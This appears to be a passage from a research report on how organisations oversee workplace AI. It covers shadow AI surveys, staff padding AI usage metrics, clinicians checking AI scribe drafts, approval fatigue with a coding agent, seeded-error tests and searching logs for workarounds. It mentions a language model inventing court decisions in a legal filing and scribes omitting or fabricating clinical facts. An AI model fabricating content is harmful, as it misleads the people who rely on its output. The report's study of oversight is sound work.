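The researchers also conclude that outright bans may be ineffective, because 67% of AI users in organisations with a ban reported conduct such as breaching policy or uploading sensitive information, compared with 56% where a policy guided use and 33% where there was no policy. This comparison is unfair to bans, because any use of generative AI breaches a ban, while employees without a policy have nothing to breach. The 67% also excludes people whom a ban stopped from using AI, because only AI users answered the question. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed, which is about 4% of all employees. Testing a ban would require comparing the share of all staff who use AI before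 and after it.

A 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn is probably the most quoted source on unapproved tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports the survey as finding that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work and 78% of those users brought their own tools, or nearly six in ten knowledge workers overall. Xia and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 78% of all 31,000 people brought their own tools, a much larger share. Microsoft sells a workplace assistant, so it benefits if employers worry about the alternatives. Bringing one's own tool also doesn't necessarily break an employer's rules.

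*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and organisations with a lot of it paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. IBM sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Even if the figures are accurate, the extra cost may not come from AI, because an organisation that doesn't control its staff's AI use may also be careless about other things that make breaches expensive.

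People probably under-report conduct that their employer forbids. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but its researchers still warn that respondents may have wanted to look good. Xia and colleagues cite research in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. This gap isn't an exact measure of dishonesty, because many people may have noticed the same user. In the Melbourne survey, 63% had seen or heard of people using AI inappropriately, while 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate. The true share could lie between these figures, but a survey can't determine it.

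The answers are also dated. Assistants have become far more capable since early 2025, and many more people use them, so an organisation would do better to ask its own staff than to assume these percentages apply.

### Reasons staff give

People use unapproved tools partly because they find the official alternative worse, slower or missing. One of Cha and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to resist using AI models before their employer approved some of them, knowing how much they could help. Another described having to choose between using AI secretly and working more slowly than colleagues. The large surveys are less helpful for understanding these motives. The Melbourne researchers asked employees which tools they used and why some never used AI, but not why someone with an approved tool might prefer a public one.

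Unclear rules are better documented. Besides the 41% of employees without any policy, 19% didn't know whether their organisation had one. In Xia and colleagues' study, a cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit to using AI daily while the employer's AI policies were still in draft, and believed that everyone used AI but "no one is saying it to each other". Employees may therefore be as quiet about their AI use under a draft policy as under a ban.

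Employees can worry both about being judged for using AI and about falling behind if they don't. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use it. Someone with both worries has good reason to use AI and hide it.

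Ignorance of AI seems a less likely cause. Employees with some AI education or training reported more careless or inappropriate use than those without (63% against 46%), though they also more often reported examining AI's output critically. The difference in careless or inappropriate use remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI, but training accounted for only about 3% of the variation. They suggest that these employees may have formed habits before their employers wrote any rules, or may feel that their skill entitles them to decide for themselves. Training in an employer's own rules, as opposed to general AI training, might still help.

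### Using AI to meet a target

Some employers want more AI use and measure it, often by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Staff told the Financial Times that some colleagues were running MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, on needless tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had said that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that employees feared managers were watching the counts anyway. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by AI use, which came down after press coverage. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft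 and Salesforce also inflating their token counts.

Amazon closed its leaderboard in May 2026. In October, a memo to its engineers called token counts a deeply flawed measure of productivity and asked them to tell their managers where AI doesn't help. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo still encourages managers to look at their heaviest and lightest AI users and to check whether the heaviest also produce more.

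Measures of use other than token counts can also be inflated. In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a worker at a multinational chain said that staff followed an AI scheduling system for a while after a supervisor came to check, then went back to arranging the work as they preferred. A report based on the days around the visit would overstate how much staff used the system.

Press reports show that people inflate their use, but not by how much. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the inflation at a large Chinese medical device company, which opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly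 pay, for repeated failures.

By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, so the rule brought in many new users. But among staff who used it at all in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each of the last few workdays of the month accounted for 7–8% of that month's queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

The researchers also had access to the text of every query. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same person had sent earlier that month, and used a language model to identify personal or off-task queries. The model agreed well with human judges on a sample of 1,000. By these measures, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The real share of padding may be higher, because neither method would have detected someone who reworded a pointless work question each time. Some people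 may have repeated a question to get a better answer, but repetition rose towards the monthly deadline and fell when the company relaxed the target.

In July, after complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target without looking at what staff had been asking. Some branches applied the new target at once, others later, and 15 kept the old one until the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare changes in use over the same months between branches that had switched and those that hadn't. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per person per month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task.

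The remaining three were useful by the researchers' definition, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 4.6 gives a range from a loss of about 12 useful queries a month to a gain of about six. The company may have lost some worthwhile use, though the number of the most work-relevant queries rose.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% among sales staff whose branches switched. The figure is based on more than 500 people in eight branches, and the researchers can't tell whether it reflects time saved, better questions or fewer end-of-month rushes. The finding that people padded their usage is much more certain. A manager who saw only the monthly totals would have concluded that adoption had fallen by nearly a third, but most of the lost queries had been sent to reach the target.

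## Whether people check what an AI assistant produces

Many deployments rely on people to check the assistant's output. Organisations tend to treat a signature on a note as proof of that check, but it shows only that someone accepted what the assistant produced, and monthly query counts show only that people opened it. Whether checking works depends on how many mistakes the output contains and how many of them people notice.

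### Errors in AI scribe drafts

Kuhn cites findings that 70% of drafts by AI scribes contained at least one error and that AI scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of key clinical elements. Each figure comes from a simulation with no real patient.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes using scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while a scribe listened. Two residents read each script with each product, which made 44 drafts. The residents then looked for errors and found 127 in 31 of the drafts (70%), an average of nearly three per draft across all 44. Omissions accounted for 88 of the errors, such as an examination that didn't record which ear the doctor had looked at. The researchers did not rate severity, and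 one missing detail was enough for a draft to count, so the 70% is weak evidence of how dangerous the drafts were.

The second figure is from Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and compared each note with a list of facts it should have contained. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong. The rate was 46.1% for the one free product and averaged about 21% for the four commercial ones. Omissions again made up about three-quarters of the errors. Two clinicians judged that, on average, three errors per visit could cause moderate or severe harm.

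The worst error involved a simulated patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The clinician ordered immediate admission and named an antibiotic, but in the free product's note, admission would be considered and antibiotics would wait for a confirmed infection. A clinician who read that would very likely notice the error. Two of the products also left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, which would be harder to notice because the note would look just like one for a patient without allergies. As Biro and colleagues point out, a clinician can recognise a wrong statement by reading it but has to remember the visit to spot an omission, which gets harder after several more patients.

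Physicians reported fewer errors in real use than researchers found in simulations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the 31 physicians in the pilot rated 356 of their own drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. But they judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report omissions of details they had forgotten. They were also volunteers who rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. The true error rate may lie between their figures and those from the simulations. All three studies tested products from early 2025 or before, and today's scribes may well do better.

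### What clinicians change and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compares the AI drafts and signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers identified 713 edited passages. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses, with some passages in more than one group. In one example, the AI scribe had written that a patient took "one pump" of an epilepsy drug twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg.

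So clinicians who edit the drafts do make corrections that matter. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers compared the drafts with the signed notes, not with what happened in the visit. The study therefore can't show how many notes clinicians left unedited or how many errors remained in the signed notes.

For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same research group interviewed 30 clinicians in early 2026. Seventeen talked about correcting inaccuracies, such as a spouse's organ transplant that the scribe had recorded as the patient's. Twenty-six talked about making notes shorter or more professional, 25 about adding detail that their specialty needs, and 25 about meeting billing, legal or evidential standards. Billing for time, for example, may depend on recording treatments that the doctor and patient discussed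 but decided against. Much of the editing therefore serves purposes other than correcting errors, and a heavily edited draft may have been accurate to begin with.

The interviews and the edits don't fully agree. Many interviewees described restoring doubt that the scribe had removed, as when a doctor says "possibly" and the draft presents the diagnosis as definite. Yet in the other study, only 4.1% of the edited passages changed how certain the note sounded. These edits may be memorable but uncommon, or clinicians may make them less often than they believe.

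Most of the interviewees were heavy users, so the study has little evidence about people who had found editing too much trouble. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) report in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* that Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and that about half had tried it by the end of March. Clinicians who stopped using it or used it only sometimes complained of wordy drafts and errors, and some said that editing took longer than writing notes their usual way. If people who find checking slow tend to give up the scribe, the remaining users will include both people whose drafts need little work and people who do little checking, and usage figures don't distinguish between them.

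Vanderbilt's training materials told clinicians to read and edit every draft, but the training was optional. Fifteen live sessions drew 25 participants in total, and most clinicians learnt from a website or by themselves. This made adoption easier but meant the hospital couldn't be sure everyone had seen the instruction.

### Why the check weakens

Long drafts take longer to check. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that a scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' own in most sections but contained more substantive information in only two. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that AI-drafted replies to patients were often too long and could take more work to edit than they saved. Doctors who spend time shortening a draft have less time to compare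 it with what the patient said. Kuhn adds that fluent writing may discourage scrutiny, since a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it doesn't look as if it needs checking.

Drafts that are usually right also give people little reason to keep reading them, as Robert Wachter's doubts about the fiftieth note suggest. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a clinician with twenty visits a day will get about one such draft a day, and will have to read all twenty to find it. Skimming a draft will usually do no harm, and the clinician may not hear about the times it does.

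As AI scribes improve, clinicians read the drafts less, because errors become rarer and reading turns up fewer of them. That doesn't necessarily make patients less safe. At twenty visits a day, if a scribe made one serious error in every 200 drafts and nobody read them, one error would reach the record every ten days. If it made one in every 20 drafts and a reader caught half, one would reach the record every two days. The danger is that a hospital will assume clinicians still check every draft and, for example, start using the scribe for more complicated patients on that basis.

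Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, whether or not they have time to read them. Anderson and colleagues warn that employers paying for AI scribe licences may press clinicians, openly or not, to see more patients. Vanderbilt chose not to require clinicians to do so. An employer that fills the time a scribe saves with extra appointments probably leaves clinicians too little time to check their notes, and its records won't show this because every note will still be signed.

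A signature can fail in the same way outside medicine. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, a lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. According to the judge's 2023 opinion, LoDuca had not read any of the decisions it cited and had reviewed it for flow and grammar. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Language models are good at flow and grammar, so checking for those would miss almost anything they invented.

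### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI assistant that writes software by itself, editing files and running commands. People can check its work by approving individual actions as it goes or by reviewing the finished code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the company designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before running a command or changing a file. It adds that people who get many such requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests.

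That figure alone is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, someone who judged every request perfectly would approve 99% of them, and so might someone who hardly looked.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software company, reports on its blog that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Approval fatigue is therefore a good explanation for the decline, but it doesn't explain the very low rate at the start. The testers may not have understood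 the commands, or they may have cared less than they would have about their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for more reliance on its classifier, so it had an interest in this result.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests without much thought. This is plausible, but people may also reject a sound plan because they want something different, whereas a routine command seldom gives them a reason to refuse. The rejection rates for plans and individual requests would differ somewhat even if people read both with equal care. Still, an organisation that wants people to think about approvals should probably ask for fewer of them, at points where the person has a real choice.

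### Shortcuts in reviewing code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee coding agents. Some oversight came before the agent started, such as setting limits on what it could delete, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, probably because small tasks finished quickly, and did most of their checking afterwards.

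This review was hard because they hadn't written the code and there was a lot of it. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They described four shortcuts:

- Some judged the work by the agent's plan. This is much quicker than reading the code, but assumes that the agent kept to the plan.
- Some relied on tests. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people could guarantee good tests, which is a demanding condition, since tests cover only what someone thought of testing.
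- Some skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes. They could spot an unnecessary function this way, but a subtle mistake inside a necessary one would be easy to miss.
- Some trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The last of these shows that people can read code without checking it. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". A log of how long the code was open would have made this look like a thorough review.

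The developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex for people to follow completely. This defence is fair, but an organisation that lists "human review" as a safeguard should find out which of these practices it means. The interviewees were experienced and mostly from one company, and they gave their agents small tasks. Review has probably become harder since then, as agents now work on large tasks for hours at a time.

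### Reviewing twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company to examine what happens to review across a whole company when output rises, which interviews can't show. In June 2025, the company set its engineers a target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

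| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The number of changes with a reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have run short of time than to have become less diligent.

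Reviewers who approve code without comment may still have checked it carefully, since good code may need no comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people reviewed AI-written code, they wrote about 9% more comments on it than on other code by the same author in the same month. One could reasonably conclude that software took over much of the routine checking and that little was lost.

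He and colleagues are more cautious, because reverts miss many defects and problems such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain may take years to appear. They see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. More practically, they found that the company's measure, merged pull requests, recorded the doubling but not the change in who was checking the code. They recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

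The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output. Their drop in review may also be smaller, or it may be larger if they lack software to do part of the reviewing.

### Edit rate, time to sign-off and approval rate

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff check an assistant's output will probably start with numbers its software already produces, but each common measure can be explained in at least two ways.

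| Result | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few edits | The draft was right | Nobody read it |
| Many edits | The clinician corrected errors | The clinician changed the style and missed the errors |
| Quick sign-off | The note was short and the visit was fresh in mind | The clinician signed without reading |
| Slow sign-off | The clinician took care | The draft sat unopened until the visit was hard to remember |
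| Nearly every request approved | The requests were safe | The person approves by habit |

Edit rate is the share of a draft's words that the person changes. The University of California, Davis pilot used a vendor's version, which divides the words added, replaced and deleted by the length of the final note. Changing "continue" to "stop" in a 300-word note gives an edit rate of 0.3%, even if it prevents serious harm, while rewording six sentences to suit the doctor's taste might give 25%. Physicians in the pilot changed a median of 9.0% of words. Ear, nose and throat doctors edited the most, changing a median of 34.4% of words in the 21 notes with edit data, yet all 26 of the drafts they rated for errors got a perfect score. These samples are small, but they suggest that edit rate may be a better measure of how well a draft suits a specialty than of how accurate it is.

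The time a draft stays open on screen can show that a clinician didn't read it thoroughly, but can't confirm that they did. The notes in the study by Anderson and colleagues averaged 444 words, which would take nearly two minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute. A clinician who had such a draft open for ten seconds did not read it all, while one who had it open for five minutes may have read it twice or been interrupted by a phone call. The time between the end of the visit and the signature is less useful, since it mostly reflects when the clinician got round to signing.

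These measures are more useful for following the same people over time than for comparing different people. The Davis researchers suggest tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily and not at all, as an early sign that review habits are changing. If a clinic's unedited share rises from 15% to 50% in three months, someone should find out why, starting with whether the vendor has improved the product. Turning the measure into a target would make it unreliable, because clinicians required to edit every note could change a word or two in each, much as staff at the Chinese medical device company sent pointless queries to reach their quota.

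None of the three measures includes the number of errors there were to catch. An approval rate of 97% or an edit rate of 2% could be excellent or terrible depending on that number, which the organisation doesn't know in ordinary work.

### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test puts known errors into simulated drafts and counts how many of them people correct. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one that Biro and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

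According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 left any given error uncorrected. So at least four physicians must have edited each faulty reply without correcting its error. Anyone using edit rate to measure checking would have counted them as having checked.

A clinic could run a small version of this for its scribe. Suppose it writes 20 fictional drafts and puts one error in each of five. Ten clinicians listen to a short recording of each visit, then edit the drafts and sign them:

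| Seeded error | Clinicians who corrected it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Left knee instead of right | 7 |
| Ten times the intended dose | 6 |
| "Continue" a drug that the doctor stopped | 5 |
| "Pneumonia" instead of "possible pneumonia" | 1 |
| Penicillin allergy left out | 1 |

The clinicians corrected 20 of a possible 50 errors (40%). The breakdown is more useful than the total because different errors may need different remedies. Telling people to read more carefully might help with the first three errors, but the allergy would need something else, such as showing the patient's recorded allergies next to the draft. The clinic should count a correction only if it fixes the seeded error, and should also check whether anyone introduced mistakes into the 15 correct drafts.

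The results are much less informative about individuals. A clinician who corrects two of five errors has a catch rate of 40%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Using such scores in appraisals would be unfair and would give staff good reason to treat the next test as an exam instead of working as they normally do.

Even a well-run test measures checking under artificial conditions. People who know they are being tested probably read more carefully than they would at the end of a full clinic. Errors are also more common in these tests than in practice, and people may look harder when they keep finding them. Nearly a quarter of the replies in the physicians' test were faulty, while the Davis physicians found a serious error in about one draft in twenty. Both effects would make the catch rate too high. It could also be too low, because participants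 don't know the fictional patients, whereas a clinician might notice at once that a note about someone they have treated for ten years is wrong. The clinic also chooses the errors, and can make the test easy or hard without meaning to. A fair selection would come from errors that clinicians have already found in the product's real drafts.

The test should take place well away from real records. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial on testing AI for patient messages, recommends an isolated environment because working inside a live record system can endanger patients and the system itself. Seeding errors adds to the risk, because if a clinician missed a false dose planted in a real draft, the patient could get that dose.

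A clinic can use a catch rate to roughly estimate how many errors remain in signed notes. If 5.3% of scribe drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss two-thirds of these, about 3.5% of signed notes will contain one, or roughly two every three days for a clinician with twenty visits a day. The two figures come from different tools and hospitals, so a clinic would need to measure both itself. It would also need to repeat the test after a major scribe update or a change in the number of patients per session, since either could change the result.

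## Searching logs for signs of workarounds

A seeded-error test takes clinicians away from their patients and measures how they check invented drafts. A log, the record a system keeps of actions taken in it, builds up during ordinary work and covers every user. An investigator can search a year of entries for skipped or hurried steps without interrupting anyone. The search finds only possible signs of workarounds, so someone still has to work out what people were doing.

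### What a log entry holds

An entry usually holds at least three pieces of information, as Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues explain in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (2021): the activity, the case it belongs to (such as one patient's admission), and the date and time. Many systems also record who carried out the activity. The entries for one case, put in order of time, form a trace. An AI scribe might leave this one after a single visit:

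| Case | Activity | Time | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 311 | Recording ended | 09:14 | Dr A |
| Visit 311 | Draft ready | 09:15 | System |
| Visit 311 | Letter sent to family doctor | 09:16 | Dr A |
| Visit 311 | Note signed | 09:21 | Dr A |

Each entry looks normal on its own, but the letter went out five minutes before it was signed, although it should have been signed first. There is also no entry for opening the draft, so the clinician may not have read it. The investigator can only spot these departures by knowing which steps the hospital expected and in what order.

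Beerepoot and colleagues took their norm from the official handbook of a Dutch hospital, which told nurses to screen patients for malnutrition after formally admitting them. In one trace, a patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and was formally admitted at 18:24. The researchers could then search for the same order in the traces of 33,613 cases. The log didn't show the reason for the early screening, but nurses explained that colleagues in the outpatient clinic or at the preoperative consultation did it to save time on the ward. The researchers saw no obvious drawback and suggested that the hospital might encourage the practice.

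Timestamps can reveal a workaround even when every step is present and in order. *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview* (Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, 2022) shows a nurse entering five vital signs for each of five patients at 8:58:07, 8:59:03, 8:59:50, 9:00:24 and 9:00:53. Nobody can measure a patient's blood pressure, temperature and the rest in 29 seconds, so the nurse had almost certainly measured all five patients earlier, written the results on paper and typed them in together. The researchers call this batching. If one of those patients had a high fever at half past eight, a doctor checking the record would not have seen it until the nurse typed it in.

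### The SWORD method

Beerepoot and colleagues knew what to search for, because interviews and observation in five other healthcare organisations had already identified 51 workarounds. The Semi-automated WORkaround Detection (SWORD) method is meant to find workarounds that nobody has listed, using 22 patterns that may indicate one. Van der Waal and colleagues took 16 of the patterns from earlier research on logs and derived the other six from 81 documented workarounds in healthcare. Eight patterns concern which activities happen, how often and in what order. Three concern the data people enter, five who does the work, and six time.

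Nine of the patterns work only if the analyst already knows what to look for. For example, an emergency department might require two pain scores before a patient goes home. An analyst who knows this rule can list every patient with fewer than two. Without knowing the rule, the analyst would see only that some patients have more scores than others. The remaining 13 patterns don't require this knowledge because they compare each case with the others in the log.

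One of these 13 measures how long after the start of a case an activity takes place. In the emergency department of a Dutch university hospital, the entry for a doctor seeing the patient came 36 minutes after arrival on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 101 minutes. In the most unusual cases it came after about 71 hours. The method scores each case by its distance from the average in standard deviations, so these cases score about 42. Patients do not wait three days in an emergency department to see a doctor, so it is much more likely that the visit was recorded late than that the doctor came late.

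Another pattern is a step recorded by fewer people than usual. Some drugs require two nurses to check the dose, and each should register the check. If one nurse registers both, the trace contains only one name where there are usually two. The entries would be identical whether the second nurse checked the dose without logging in or there was no second check. A third pattern is one person repeating an activity several times in a row. For example, a nurse who is waiting for a doctor to finish a discharge letter, and doesn't expect the doctor to mention when it is ready, may open the same page repeatedly.

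### From a flagged case to a confirmed workaround

The researchers then tried the method on one typical week in two departments of the same hospital. The emergency department had 341 cases and 7,764 entries, and a ward for patients with stroke and similar conditions had 31 cases and 2,148 entries. The data supported nine of the 13 patterns. For each one, the analyst ranked the cases from most to least unusual and showed a doctor from that department the top results, usually 30, with the full trace of the most unusual case. The doctor then said whether the results suggested a workaround or something else.

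They found 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward. The doctors recognised eight of them from the ranked lists alone and three by reading a complete trace. These are five of the 11:

| Department | Sign in the log | Doctor's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No entry for a nurse seeing the patient | The patient was never there. Staff couldn't easily register a new patient on a ward at the weekend, so they did it through the emergency department |
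| Emergency | A stay of more than three days | The patient had gone home, but nobody had time for the compulsory discharge checks, so staff left the patient on the screen with the label "Administrative" |
| Emergency | Unusually many staff in one case | When the department was busy, one nurse checked the measurements and another entered them |
| Ward | The same treatment overview saved several times in a row | A nurse was opening an old overview to copy text from it |
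| Ward | A long gap between arrival and a change of room | A dying patient had been in a special-purpose room that staff then needed for someone else |

Some of these findings matter beyond the individual cases. If a manager used the same log to calculate the average wait in the emergency department, patients who had already gone home would inflate the result.

Patterns about time accounted for 13 of the 18 occasions on which a pattern led to a workaround, counting a type of workaround once for each pattern that found it. This is encouraging for anyone investigating an AI assistant, since nearly all software records times but few systems record why someone did something.

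The method needed one interview of an hour and a half with each doctor, while earlier studies based on interviews and observation had taken 20 to 30 hours of experts' time. The analyst's work offsets much of this saving, because extracting and preparing hospital data is slow. A doctor recognised the behaviour as a familiar workaround, but nobody confirmed this by asking the staff in those particular cases what they had done. Both experts were doctors, although nurses made many of the entries, and the researchers expect that nurses would have identified more. The study is good evidence that an analyst who knows little about a department can find real workarounds in its log, but it does not reliably show how many there are.

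Researchers have since used the method to find workarounds elsewhere. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024) reports two types in the finance processes of an academic institution, where staff used the findings to improve the process. It also reports seven more from another healthcare study, which added machine learning to reduce the time spent on interviews. The paper presents a free program that applies nine of the patterns to any log in a simple table format. The user matches the log's columns to six standard ones: the case, the activity, its start, its end, the time someone logged it, and the person. Only the case is essential, but each missing column rules out some patterns.

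### False alarms and common habits

Ranking cases by how unusual they are puts some at the top even in a department where everyone follows the procedure, so a high-ranked case may not involve a workaround. Some patients with no entry for a nurse had left before a nurse could see them. Patients who stay for weeks also meet more staff than those who stay a night, so the researchers had to adjust for the length of the trace to avoid flagging long stays.

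The clearest warning comes from the 2022 paper. In the emergency department, a nurse and a doctor should each see the patient, so the researchers searched a year of data for cases where one person had logged both steps. In all 5,460 cases with both entries, the same person had apparently logged both. Van der Waal and colleagues drew no conclusion without an expert, because the official procedure might have differed from what they expected. Later data from the same department include a user for every activity except these two, so the matches may reflect how the system fills in a field. In that case, reporting them as missed examinations would have caused needless alarm.

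Missed workarounds are harder to notice than false alarms. Most of the 13 patterns detect departures from what is usual, so they work best on rare behaviour. Van der Waal and colleagues note that an effective workaround may spread until it is more common than the official procedure. If nine in ten clinicians sign drafts without reading them, the one who reads them will look unusual.

Unusually quick steps are also hard to detect, because a duration can't fall below zero but can be very long. Suppose clinicians keep a draft open for three minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes because some leave it open while they do something else. A draft open for 20 minutes scores 4.25 and goes near the top of the list. A draft signed after two seconds scores about −0.7, so it doesn't stand out. The researchers noticed that they were mostly finding exceptionally high values in their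 own data, and they suggest using better statistics. A clinic looking for unread drafts would do better with a fixed rule, such as flagging any draft open for less time than anyone would need to read it.

### Work that leaves no entry

Logs record only what people do in the system and when they do it there. Hospital staff sometimes phone the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription has arrived, and the logs include neither the call nor the answer. Koppel and colleagues' override logs had the same limitation, and they contributed evidence for only three of 15 types of barcode workaround.

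*Process Mining Using Electronic Health Records Data* (Martin, Gielen and Bergs, 2024) compared what five nurses on a Belgian hospital ward did with what they entered in the record, over 35 working hours. Only four of the 38 different activities observed left an explicit trace in the record: taking vital signs, preparing medication, giving it, and changing a patient's position to prevent bedsores. Free-text notes gave indirect hints of a few others.

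The entries that did exist often had the wrong time. Nurses usually did a round of their patients before updating the record. When they corrected the time by hand, they tended to enter the same approximate time, such as five o'clock, for the whole round. Sometimes they recorded drugs as given while they were still loading the trolley. Only the nurse responsible for a patient could make entries, so a colleague who helped would pass on a paper note, and the work was logged under the responsible nurse's name.

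A study of five nurses on one ward can't show how common this is elsewhere, and the nurses knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the result fits van der Waal and colleagues' batching data, and it limits what a log can prove. An early entry for a drug could mean that the nurse gave it early or hadn't given it yet.

How much the gap matters depends on the question. Martin and colleagues note that a hospital that only wants to know the order in which a patient received several drugs could manage with times accurate to the hour, while one studying nurses' workload would need much more precise times. An AI scribe can record times more precisely than a ward record because opening, editing and signing a draft all happen in software, which can time them to the second. These times can show that a clinician signed a draft too quickly to have read it, but they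 can't confirm that the clinician did read it.

### How workarounds change over time

Once analysts know what a workaround looks like in the logs, they can search older logs to see when people started using it. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, van der Waal, Van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) did this for ten workarounds across 13 years of records from a large teaching hospital, and used historical documents to identify incidents that might explain the changes. Some workarounds remained stable. Others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, and a workaround could move from one kind of change to another.

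A single audit can't show whether a workaround is a temporary fix or a settled habit, though people often assume one or the other. An investigator who finds that 12% of notes went unread in March doesn't know whether the figure was 3% in January or has been 12% for years, and should run the same search on earlier months before suggesting a cause.

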